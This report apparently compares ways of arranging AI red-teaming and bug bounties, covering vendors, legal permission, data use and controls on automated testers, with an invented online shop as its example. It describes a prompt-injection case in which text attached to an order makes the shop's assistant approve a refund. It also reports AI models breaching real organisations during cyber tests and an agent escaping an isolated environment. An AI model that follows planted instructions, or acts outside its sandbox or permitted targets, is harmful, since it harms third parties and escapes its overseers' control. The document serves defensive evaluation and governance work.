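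The purchase is therefore mainly about using AI as a testing tool. Mayhem's software could help the shop find flaws in the payment service behind its assistant, but nothing in the description suggests that it tests how a chatbot responds to prompt injection.

Gerry and Brumley, the chief executives of Bugcrowd and Mayhem, divide the work by stage. Mayhem's software tests a product while developers are still building it. After release, hackers look for the remaining flaws, and some automated testing continues. Gerry and Brumley promise clients "virtually no noise/false positives" from the software but offer no measurements.

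Gerry and Brumley also present the deal as good for hackers, who they say can concentrate on critical flaws that AI can't find. They say information from automated tests will help clients choose targets and scope in ways that raise potential rewards. This may be true for hackers who specialise in business logic, but probably not for those who earn their living from routine flaws. They also promise hackers a key role in planning, carrying out and validating agentic tests, but don't explain how Bugcrowd would pay for that work.

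Bugcrowd's ownership of Mayhem's software gives the client a simpler contract but creates a conflict of interest. If the software and a hacker find the same flaw in the shop's website on the same afternoon, and Bugcrowd handles triage, it has to decide whether the hacker or its own software was first. The shop might not mind, since it saves a reward if the software gets the credit, but hackers who distrust the decision may take their best findings to another programme. Timestamps that both sides can see would settle most of these disputes.

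### IBM's Granite programme

AI developers also hire platforms to test their models. IBM hired HackerOne to test Granite, its family of publicly downloadable models for businesses. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* describes a programme in which HackerOne invites selected researchers from its community, and IBM offers up to $100,000 in total for successful attacks.

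The hackers attack Granite while Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens for harmful content and attacks, is running. IBM reasons that a jailbreak Guardian already blocks would be of little use, because businesses are supposed to deploy the two together. This makes the test more realistic for businesses that follow IBM's advice, but it reveals less about the risk to companies that use Granite without Guardian.

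IBM reports that jailbreaks on HarmBench, a common benchmark for attacks on language models, succeed only 0.03 percent of the time against Granite with Guardian, so it had good reason to look beyond standard tests. A team at IBM Research monitors the hackers' reports and uses them to generate synthetic training data, so a few human attacks can yield many examples for training later versions of Granite.

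The $100,000 limit applies to the whole programme rather than to each jailbreak. For comparison, Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers. Neither IBM nor HackerOne announced the reward per finding, which a hacker would need to decide whether the work was worthwhile.

IBM sets the scope, pays the rewards and gains from a reassuring result, while HackerOne has a commercial reason to keep IBM as a client. If the programme found few jailbreaks, an outsider could not tell whether Granite was robust or the hackers had barely tried. IBM could make the result more convincing by publishing the number of active participants, their hours and the reasons for rejecting reports. Granite is also easier to check than a closed model, because independent researchers can download both models and repeat the attacks without IBM's permission.

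### Gray Swan

Some security firms build their own community of ethical hackers. Gray Swan does this through public competitions, and says it adds the techniques used in them to Shade, its automated attacker. Because Gray Swan both collects and automates the attacks, it can avoid some of the problems of handing findings from one firm to another.

This arrangement is less generous to the hackers, because someone whose attack succeeds may win prize money once, while Gray Swan can keep selling software that uses the technique. Entrants may want to check what rights they give up before they submit their best work.

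The AI developers who sponsor the competitions also make many of the models under attack, so Gray Swan has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing them. Published results do name the models that did badly, which is some reassurance. A client that orders a private test can't rely on the same publicity and should ask whether the firm also works for the developer of its model.

### OpenAI, Hacktron and Cathedral

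OpenAI now gives some outside testers the same models it uses itself. On 2 November 2026, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems would work alongside its staff in a security sprint, a short period of concentrated testing and repair. Asianet Newsable reports that an earlier sprint involved a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to investigate flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare repairs for review.

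Hacktron made a similar agreement that month. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, writes that the company's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and prioritise connections with third-party services. Zhang adds that the collaboration follows the firm's work in OpenAI's bug bounty.

As part of that work, Hacktron's researchers got into some OpenAI employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts in July and reached the company's private code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they built part of the attack with Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly fixed its side within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500.

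The payment was low partly because of the bounty's scope. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the bounty covered only the flaw in OpenAI's login system. The attack had started in OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another firm's software and was out of scope. The three researchers had spent almost $3,000 on the model, which left them about $3,500 for their work.

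A criminal would not have cared which company maintained the forum. The new agreement is better suited to such attacks because it starts with the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' software. The bounty still mattered because it let a small firm without a contract show OpenAI that the problem existed.

Hacktron also gets wider access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red, the level of the Daybreak scheme for red teaming, penetration tests and other closely governed work. In August, OpenAI had expanded a related partner programme and named 16 companies, including Accenture, IBM, NCC Group, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. These partners can use the models to test their clients' systems. As Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains, the models stay with the partners and the clients get only the results.

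If the shop hired one of these partners, it could read about an attack but might be unable to repeat the test without hiring the partner again, so it should ask for the exact inputs and a regression test that runs on ordinary software. It also can't assume that a partner uses safeguards such as identity checks, logging or human oversight, because Help Net Security notes that no fixed set applies to every job.

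OpenAI gets testers with unusually good access, but they are less independent than ordinary bounty hunters. Hacktron now depends on OpenAI for work and tools, so it has something to lose if it publishes a result that embarrasses OpenAI. Its researchers may also find fewer surprises if they use the same models as OpenAI's engineers. Zhang doesn't mention whether they may still use competitors' models, which would be sensible to allow because that is how they first broke in.

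### OpenAI's higher rewards

Researchers without a partnership can still use OpenAI's bug bounty, and the company raised the rewards on the day it announced the Cathedral agreement. Asianet Newsable describes a more than fourfold increase for critical vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports more precisely that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, so a particular reward might have risen by more or less.

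The highest base reward is still $100,000, the level OpenAI set in *Security on the path to AGI* when it raised the maximum from $20,000. OpenAI has since added bonuses for high-quality reports, flaws in recent features and researchers' loyalty to the programme.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.15 for quality and 1.30 for a recent feature, and a final sum of $171,925. If all the bonuses multiply, the top loyalty level must add another factor of 1.15. The same factors can be applied to the $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical flaw in a core product:

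| | Critical flaw | Exceptional critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest base reward | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| With a high-quality report | $34,500 | $115,000 |
| Also in a recent feature | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| Also at the top loyalty level | $51,577 | $171,925 |

The last figure for a critical flaw matches an example from OpenAI. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise almost eightfold, from $6,500 to $51,577. Bonuses account for nearly half of that increase, and the base reward rises about 4.6 times. A newcomer who reports the same flaw well, but in an older feature, might get $34,500.

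OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Hacktron's $6,500 bounty was too old to qualify, since it was already public by September.

Higher rewards make difficult flaws more worth looking for, and the quality bonus encourages researchers to include a reliable proof of concept. But outside researchers may lose out to OpenAI's own engineers, who use its models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test repairs. The loyalty bonus also favours established researchers over talented beginners, because two people can earn different sums for identical reports.

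### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced an alliance that combines grants with practical testing. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some labs study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, while others study how AI could help defenders. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its AI Red Team for tests that need knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field.

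A lab that receives an unrestricted gift from Microsoft doesn't have to test a Microsoft product, meet a product team's requirements or deliver anything by a certain date. This makes it freer than a bounty hunter whose income depends on what one company's bounty program covers, but it also means Microsoft can't count on the lab to test its next model. The specialists work directly on the systems Microsoft wants examined, so they are closer to ordinary outside testers.

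Microsoft chose which labs to support, and a lab that hopes for another gift may hesitate to criticise it. Microsoft's announcement doesn't state the size of the gifts or how the company chose the recipients. It also doesn't explain how the company will pay the specialists, whether they may publish their findings or who will judge those findings. The specialists' independence will depend on those terms.

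The network could supply expertise that a general bounty might miss. If the shop opened a Hungarian website, for example, a bounty might attract nobody who knew the local forms of refund fraud. Microsoft can afford to maintain a network for such cases, but the shop would do better to pay one or two suitable people for a few days.

### When the tester also sells the repair

Many firms that find flaws also sell ways to fix them. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* lists automated red teaming, guardrails, prompt hardening and help with repairs among SPLX's services. OpenAI's partners can also do both. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* argues that a report alone protects nobody, and that partners already know their clients' systems well enough to work out which flaws matter and how to fix them.

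This argument is reasonable, particularly for a small company without security staff. A firm that found a flaw already knows the conditions under which it occurs and can start repairing it immediately.

The seller's most profitable remedy may not be the best one. In the invented gift message case, a firm that sells guardrails would naturally suggest a better filter, but the repair that worked was a rule in the shop's own payment service. The shop's programmer could write that rule once, with no monthly fee. A seller also has a reason to rate flaws as severe before the client has bought the remedy.

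Once a firm's guardrail protects the assistant, its incentive reverses. The firm would like the guardrail to pass the retest, and it may run the same attacks that it used to develop the guardrail.

Separating every test from every repair would be expensive, and a particular seller may not act on its incentive. The shop can get most of the protection by having the seller do the first test and the repair, and someone else do the retest. Even a two-day retest by an independent hacker who hasn't seen the seller's attack library would be useful. The initial report should also describe the cause of each flaw without mentioning the seller's products, so that the shop's programmers can suggest a cheaper repair.

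### Choosing an arrangement

These comparisons are judgements based on the published terms, and a particular contract could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Speed | Confidentiality | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two allied firms | Fairly high | Whatever the client grants | Two firms must coordinate | Two firms and the hackers may see the results | Each firm gains if its own share of the work grows |
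| Platform with its own software | Fairly high | Can include unreleased software | Software can start while the platform recruits hackers | One firm and the hackers | The platform may have to judge its own software against its hackers |
| Developer hires a platform | Limited by the developer's scope and payment | Good, if the developer provides it | Takes time to invite and brief people | Invited hackers only | The developer gains from a reassuring result |
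| Firm with its own community | Depends on who sponsors the test | Often only the product's normal inputs and outputs | Quick for a scan, slower for a competition | Low in a public competition | The firm profits from reusing hackers' attacks |
| Developer lends its models | Low | Potentially the deepest | Fast, because both teams work together | High, with few people involved | Testers depend on the developer for work and tools |
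| Funded research network | High for labs with unrestricted gifts | Not guaranteed | Slow for research, possibly faster for specialists | Lower if researchers publish | Researchers may want further funding |

Testers with more access to a company's systems tend to be less independent of it. A company shows its internal systems to people it trusts, and those people have more to lose by criticising it in public. Large developers can use several arrangements at once, as OpenAI does with its partners and its bounty, so that outsiders may find flaws the partners overlook.

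The easiest choice for the shop is probably a platform that already offers both people and software, provided the software really tests language models. An alliance makes more sense if each firm is clearly better at its own part and one of them takes responsibility for the whole job. The shop has no advanced models to lend and too little money for a research network.

### Terms to settle in writing

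Whatever the arrangement, the shop should agree on these points before testing starts:

- Which company is responsible for the whole test, and which others will work on it as subcontractors.
- Who chooses the hackers, how many will actively take part, and whether the shop may reject someone.
- Which versions, tools and outside services the test covers, and how the testers should handle an attack that crosses into another company's software. If they find a flaw there, somebody has to report it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) makes such reports private at first and has a security engineer review any flaw that an automated system found, which would be a reasonable model for the shop.
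- Who triages reports and how quickly, how many successful tries confirm a flaw, and who decides between a hacker and the software when both find it.
- Who owns the attacks, conversation logs and regression tests, and in what format the shop will receive them. The contract should also state whether the seller may train its software on the attacks or try them on other clients.
- Who may publish a finding, when, and under whose name. OpenAI, for example, credits reporters who ask for it in any advisory it publishes about their flaw.
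- Whether the seller may offer repairs, at what separate price, and who will do the retest.
- What happens if a partner changes owner, ends the alliance or loses access to the model it uses. The shop should be able to leave, take its regression tests with it and have the seller delete its data.
- Which figures the final report will contain. They should include people's hours, automated attempts, false alarms and the number of distinct flaws at each severity, with a note of whether people or software found each one. If the seller promises to save time or money, the contract should name the baseline too.

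## Legal permission, confidentiality and control of automated testers

The online shop can give testers permission to attack its own assistant, but other companies own the model, process the payments and deliver the parcels. Each has its own rules, and the shop's permission may not protect a tester who breaks them.

### Why AI testing needs explicit permission

Many countries make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who gets the shop's assistant to insult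 customers has found a real problem, but it may not count as a security flaw. The policy also doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries or stop a company from suing.

Typing a jailbreak into an ordinary chat window may not involve breaking into a system, but it can still violate an AI company's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid users to provoke harmful output, which is a red teamer's job. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer then offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

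If the shop's testers send hundreds of requests for dangerous information through its account, the AI developer might suspend the account, which would take the live assistant offline. The shop should get the developer's written permission before testing, and preferably use a separate account.

An assistant with tools can also carry an attack into somebody else's system. For example, a planted instruction could make an assistant that books courier collections book thousands of them, even though the courier never agreed to a test. Hackrate's *HackGate Gateway Services*, the terms for a gateway that records testers' network traffic, requires the client to exclude every system that is not under its sole control. Read literally, this rule would also exclude the rented model, so the shop should ask how Hackrate applies it to AI products.

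### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its clients can adopt. Clients that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim over authorised research.

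The promise covers work such as probing a model's behaviour, bypassing its safety measures and looking for unintended outputs, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. An older HackerOne statement covers research on conventional software and applies to new programmes by default. Clients must opt in to the AI version, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off.

Under HackerOne's guidance, an adopter also should not decide alone whether disputed research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection afterwards because it dislikes the result. Extortion never counts as good faith. In borderline cases, HackerOne advises researchers to ask before they act.

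Clear authorisation may also benefit clients. If a tester extracts a real customer's address, the shop may have to decide whether this is a reportable data breach. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a breach under some privacy laws, but acknowledges that the law is uncertain, so the shop would still need legal advice.

The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't expand a programme's scope. The shop cannot make promises on behalf of the AI developer, the courier or a public prosecutor. "Support" against third parties is also vague, since HackerOne's announcement doesn't commit adopters to paying a researcher's legal costs.

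GitHub offers more specific protection in its own bug bounty program. Before it passes details of a report to an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only if the researcher agrees in writing. The shop could follow the same procedure if a hacker found a flaw that also affected its courier.

### The dispute over researchers' reports

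HackerOne launched an agentic pentest in January 2026. In launch text reprinted by CIO Influence, it described its agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" drawn from years of testing real companies' systems. Researchers wondered whether this intelligence included their own reports.

Хакер, a Russian security magazine, quoted a former HackerOne bounty hunter who hoped the company had not used his reports to train its agents. Researchers objected partly because they had sold each finding for a single reward and now feared that HackerOne was using the findings to build a competitor to them.

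Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, replied in February that the company does not use researchers' reports or clients' confidential data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve generative AI models, either itself or through outside providers. She added that its contracts forbid the providers to do so.

Competitors then stated their own positions. Intigriti's chief executive, Stijn Jans, told researchers that their work belongs to them and that his company uses AI only for the mutual benefit of researchers and clients. Bugcrowd's terms already barred third parties from training AI models on researchers' or clients' data. SC Media reported both as policies against training on researchers' data, but the details in Хакер are narrower, since Jans spoke about ownership and purpose and Bugcrowd's rule concerned third parties. Researchers would still need to ask what each platform itself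 may do with their data.

HackerOne's contract had given researchers some reason for suspicion. Under its general terms, which took effect in July, the company could use confidential information, including the content of researchers' reports, to improve its services (HackerOne, 2024). The terms listed "to train AI models" as an example of such use, but didn't allow the company to disclose the information to unauthorised third parties in the process. They allowed more than Sprague said the company did, though they don't prove that it trained a model on reports.

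After the dispute, HackerOne announced that it would update its terms. New versions for researchers and clients took effect on 11 May 2026 and treat the two groups differently.

| Document | What HackerOne may do | What it promises about training |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher terms, March 2025 | Use reports to provide and improve its services, consistently with the confidentiality rules | Nothing specific |
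| Researcher terms, May 2026 | Use reports for its business purposes, including developing products | Nothing specific; refers readers to separate documentation |
| Client AI terms, May 2026 | Use client input to train AI features that are not generative | No training of generative models without the client's consent |

HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) includes a contractual promise to clients that has no equivalent in the researchers' terms. The new licence that researchers grant to the company (HackerOne, 2026) is also worded more broadly than the previous year's (HackerOne, 2025).

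HackerOne does make the promise to researchers elsewhere. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026) write that the company does not train or improve generative models on confidential researcher data. This is useful evidence of current policy, but a company can usually change a blog post more easily than a contract. Researchers would have stronger assurance if HackerOne put the same sentence in their terms.

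### Training, retrieval and learned methods

Much of the dispute is about what "trained" means. Suppose a hacker reports the gift message attack, in which text attached to an order gets the shop's assistant to approve a refund. A platform could use the report in at least three ways.

A testing company could train a model on a client's report, which changes the model's parameters. The model might then try attacks like those in the report on other clients, or occasionally reproduce confidential details. Removing the report's influence later would be difficult because nobody can identify which parameters contain it.

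It could instead keep the report in a database. If the shop asks how it handled similar cases, software finds the old report and adds it to the model's prompt. The model uses the report for that answer, but its parameters stay the same. According to HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, the company's AI system works this way and retrieves only what the person asking already has permission to see. If the shop deletes the report and no copies remain, the system can no longer retrieve it.

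Finally, an employee could read many such reports, notice that assistants often trust text attached to orders, and write a general test for that weakness. The test might contain no client data and none of the hackers' words, but it would still turn what they discovered into a product.

HackerOne says its testing agents are based on methods that experts developed, partly through experience with its researcher community. According to the company's *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest*, these agents cannot see past bounty reports while attacking a system unless a user supplies one, for example to retest a repair. These statements are compatible with Sprague's denial, but researchers could still be right that their work helped build the product, even if no generative model ever trained on their reports.

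The denial also covers only generative AI. HackerOne acknowledges that it has long used other machine learning models for tasks such as classifying vulnerabilities. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a critical blog post, notes that the company also advertises a validation product as drawing on more than 12 years of real vulnerability data. The product description would be clearer if it stated which data the company uses for each purpose and whether the results help other clients.

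### Confidential material and publication

Testing the shop's assistant produces sensitive material even if nothing goes wrong. The testers may see the system prompt, internal policies and unfinished features, and their logs may contain customers' names. Using invented accounts and orders avoids exposing real customers.

If testers cannot avoid using real data, they should stop as soon as they have proved the flaw. If an assistant leaks addresses, for example, one address is enough to prove it. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to take only the actions "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists, and prohibits them from copying out or deleting data.

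Automated testing can spread the data further. If the software sends every reply to another company's judge model, that company receives whatever the assistant leaked. Singh and Prins say HackerOne's AI providers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, keep none of the data they process for it. The shop should ask any other seller for the same commitment and a list of the companies that process the data.

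Dangerous outputs need stricter handling because the text could help someone cause harm. If a jailbreak gets detailed weapons instructions from the assistant, the hacker shouldn't paste them into an ordinary ticket that dozens of employees can open. The hacker can name the subject and describe the result in the report, and put the full text in a restricted store for the few people who need to check it. After checking the text, they can delete it and keep a record of the decision.

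A contract may offer little compensation if someone leaks confidential information. Under HackerOne's 2024 general terms, a client and HackerOne could each normally owe the other no more than the client's fees for the previous 12 months. HackerOne capped its liability to a researcher at $1,000. The shop might lose far more than a year's fees if someone leaked a working refund attack before the shop had a fix.

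However, keeping an attack secret puts others at risk. Gray Swan's competitions showed that some attacks also work on other models, so the attack found on the shop's assistant might work on other shops' assistants. If the contract forbids the hacker to tell anyone, those shops cannot protect themselves, and criminals may find the same attack independently.

Anthropic tries to balance these interests by supporting researchers' right to publish while asking to coordinate the timing. The shop could warn the AI developer and any affected supplier immediately, repair its own system, and then let the hacker publish a general description. This could leave out the exact message, since other companies mainly need to know that text attached to an order can carry instructions. A fixed deadline, extended if a repair is unusually hard, would prevent the shop from delaying publication indefinitely.

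Researchers may also have become less willing to publish. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes hackers' long tradition of openly sharing attacks and tools. A public write-up helps defenders and other researchers, but it may now also be used to train a product that competes with its author.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was supposed to attack a simulated target but mistakenly treated the real systems as part of the simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

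An outside company provided the test environment, and Anthropic named the security firm Irregular as its evaluation partner. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the models access to the open internet. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse.

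Responsibility therefore seems to be shared between whoever had to set up the network correctly and whoever had to check it before releasing a model trained to behave as an attacker would in these exercises. Anthropic said, "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." This commits Anthropic to fixing the problems but doesn't show how the two companies had divided the work.

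The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports a later temporary halt in training, stronger security procedures and organisational changes.

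Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. If its staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. An automatic alarm for unexpected outside connections would have been much more likely to catch them, and could have done so in April.

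bne IntelliNews reports that in OpenAI's incident, an agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment that was meant to be isolated, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the configuration might have prevented the Anthropic incidents but not this one, so a tester who uses a capable agent needs additional controls in case the isolation fails.

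### Controls on an automated tester

The important limits should be in separate software that the agent cannot change. An instruction in the shop's software to "attack only the test copy of the assistant" is inadequate on its own because, as the Anthropic incidents show, a model that misidentifies its environment may break the rule by mistake.

The most basic control is a list of permitted targets. A gateway between the agent and the network can block any connection to a target that isn't on the list. For the shop, the list might contain the test assistant and the dummy payment service. Entries should be exact addresses, because a company name could also cover its live website or a supplier's server.

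Network isolation goes further by blocking all outside connections. This is hard for an assistant that calls a rented model over the internet, but the operator can allow that one connection and block the rest. Before each run, a harmless program inside the test environment should try to contact a blocked outside address. If it succeeds, the run should not start.

Rate limits protect the target from overload and give people time to react. The regression test for the gift message began with 120 versions sent ten times each, or 1,200 messages. At 20 messages a minute, sending them takes an hour, and an operator could notice a problem in that time. Without a limit, the software might finish before anyone had looked. A separate spending limit would prevent a faulty agent from running up a large bill.

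Logs should record every message, tool call and network connection, with the time and the version of the agent. They need to be stored where the agent cannot edit them. Hackrate's gateway requires testers to log in and records their traffic during an agreed period of at least five days, which helps the client tell a test from a real attack. However, the shop would have to inform everyone with access to the monitored systems and get their consent.

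Some steps should wait for a person's approval. For the shop, these might include any payment, message to an outside company or deletion of data. If the agent asks permission for every search, the operator may start approving requests without reading them, so it is better to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

HackerOne lets clients set the scope, manage the testing rate, identify test traffic and end an engagement. Its agents also adjust their intensity and try gentler techniques first on sensitive live systems. This helps, but it depends on the agent's judgement and is weaker than a fixed limit. According to Singh and Prins, paying bounties and changing scope require human approval by default. Those are administrative decisions, so a buyer should also ask which steps of an attack require approval.

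A stop switch should end all the agent's running processes, cancel its queued tasks, block its network connection and revoke the passwords and access keys it was using, because closing the agent's window is not enough. The team should try the switch before the test begins. Somebody has to be available to use it, so an overnight run needs either a person on duty or an alarm that stops the software automatically.

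Independent hackers who bring their own agents need similar rules. HackerOne forbids fully autonomous tools and requires a person to confirm each finding before submission. This is hard to reconcile with the valid reports it has counted from fully autonomous agents. Operators remain responsible for what their tools do. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, examined the records of 590 HackerOne programmes in May and argued that such tools must now follow written conduct rules as well as find bugs. The shop should state in its own programme whether it allows automated tools, and at what rate.

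### Testing duties in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. It covers models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty took effect in August 2025, although providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

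The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to the signatories' own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after searching early.

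The code also addresses several problems that safe harbors are meant to solve. After a model's release, signatories give some independent evaluators free access for research. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and not to train models on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Signatories may normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days.

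A bounty programme would probably not satisfy these requirements on its own. Bounty hunters choose what to examine, so a developer cannot show that the hunters covered every systemic risk or spent enough time on each. But a private bounty with selected experts, a defined risk to test and good records could supply part of the evidence. Anthropic's bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks are closer to this than an open offer to pay for any bug.

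An automated scan can produce a precise record of what it tested, but a fixed set of old prompts is hard to describe as state of the art, and a scan that the developer runs itself is not an independent evaluation. An outside evaluator could reasonably use automated tools as part of a broader assessment.

The online shop has no duty under Article 55, because it rents its model. A customer-service assistant would not usually count as a high-risk system under the Act either, but software that screens job applicants would. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to make these systems resistant to attacks such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. The Act does not specifically require bounties or pentests, so a provider could use either, but would have to show that the tests matched the risks of its system.
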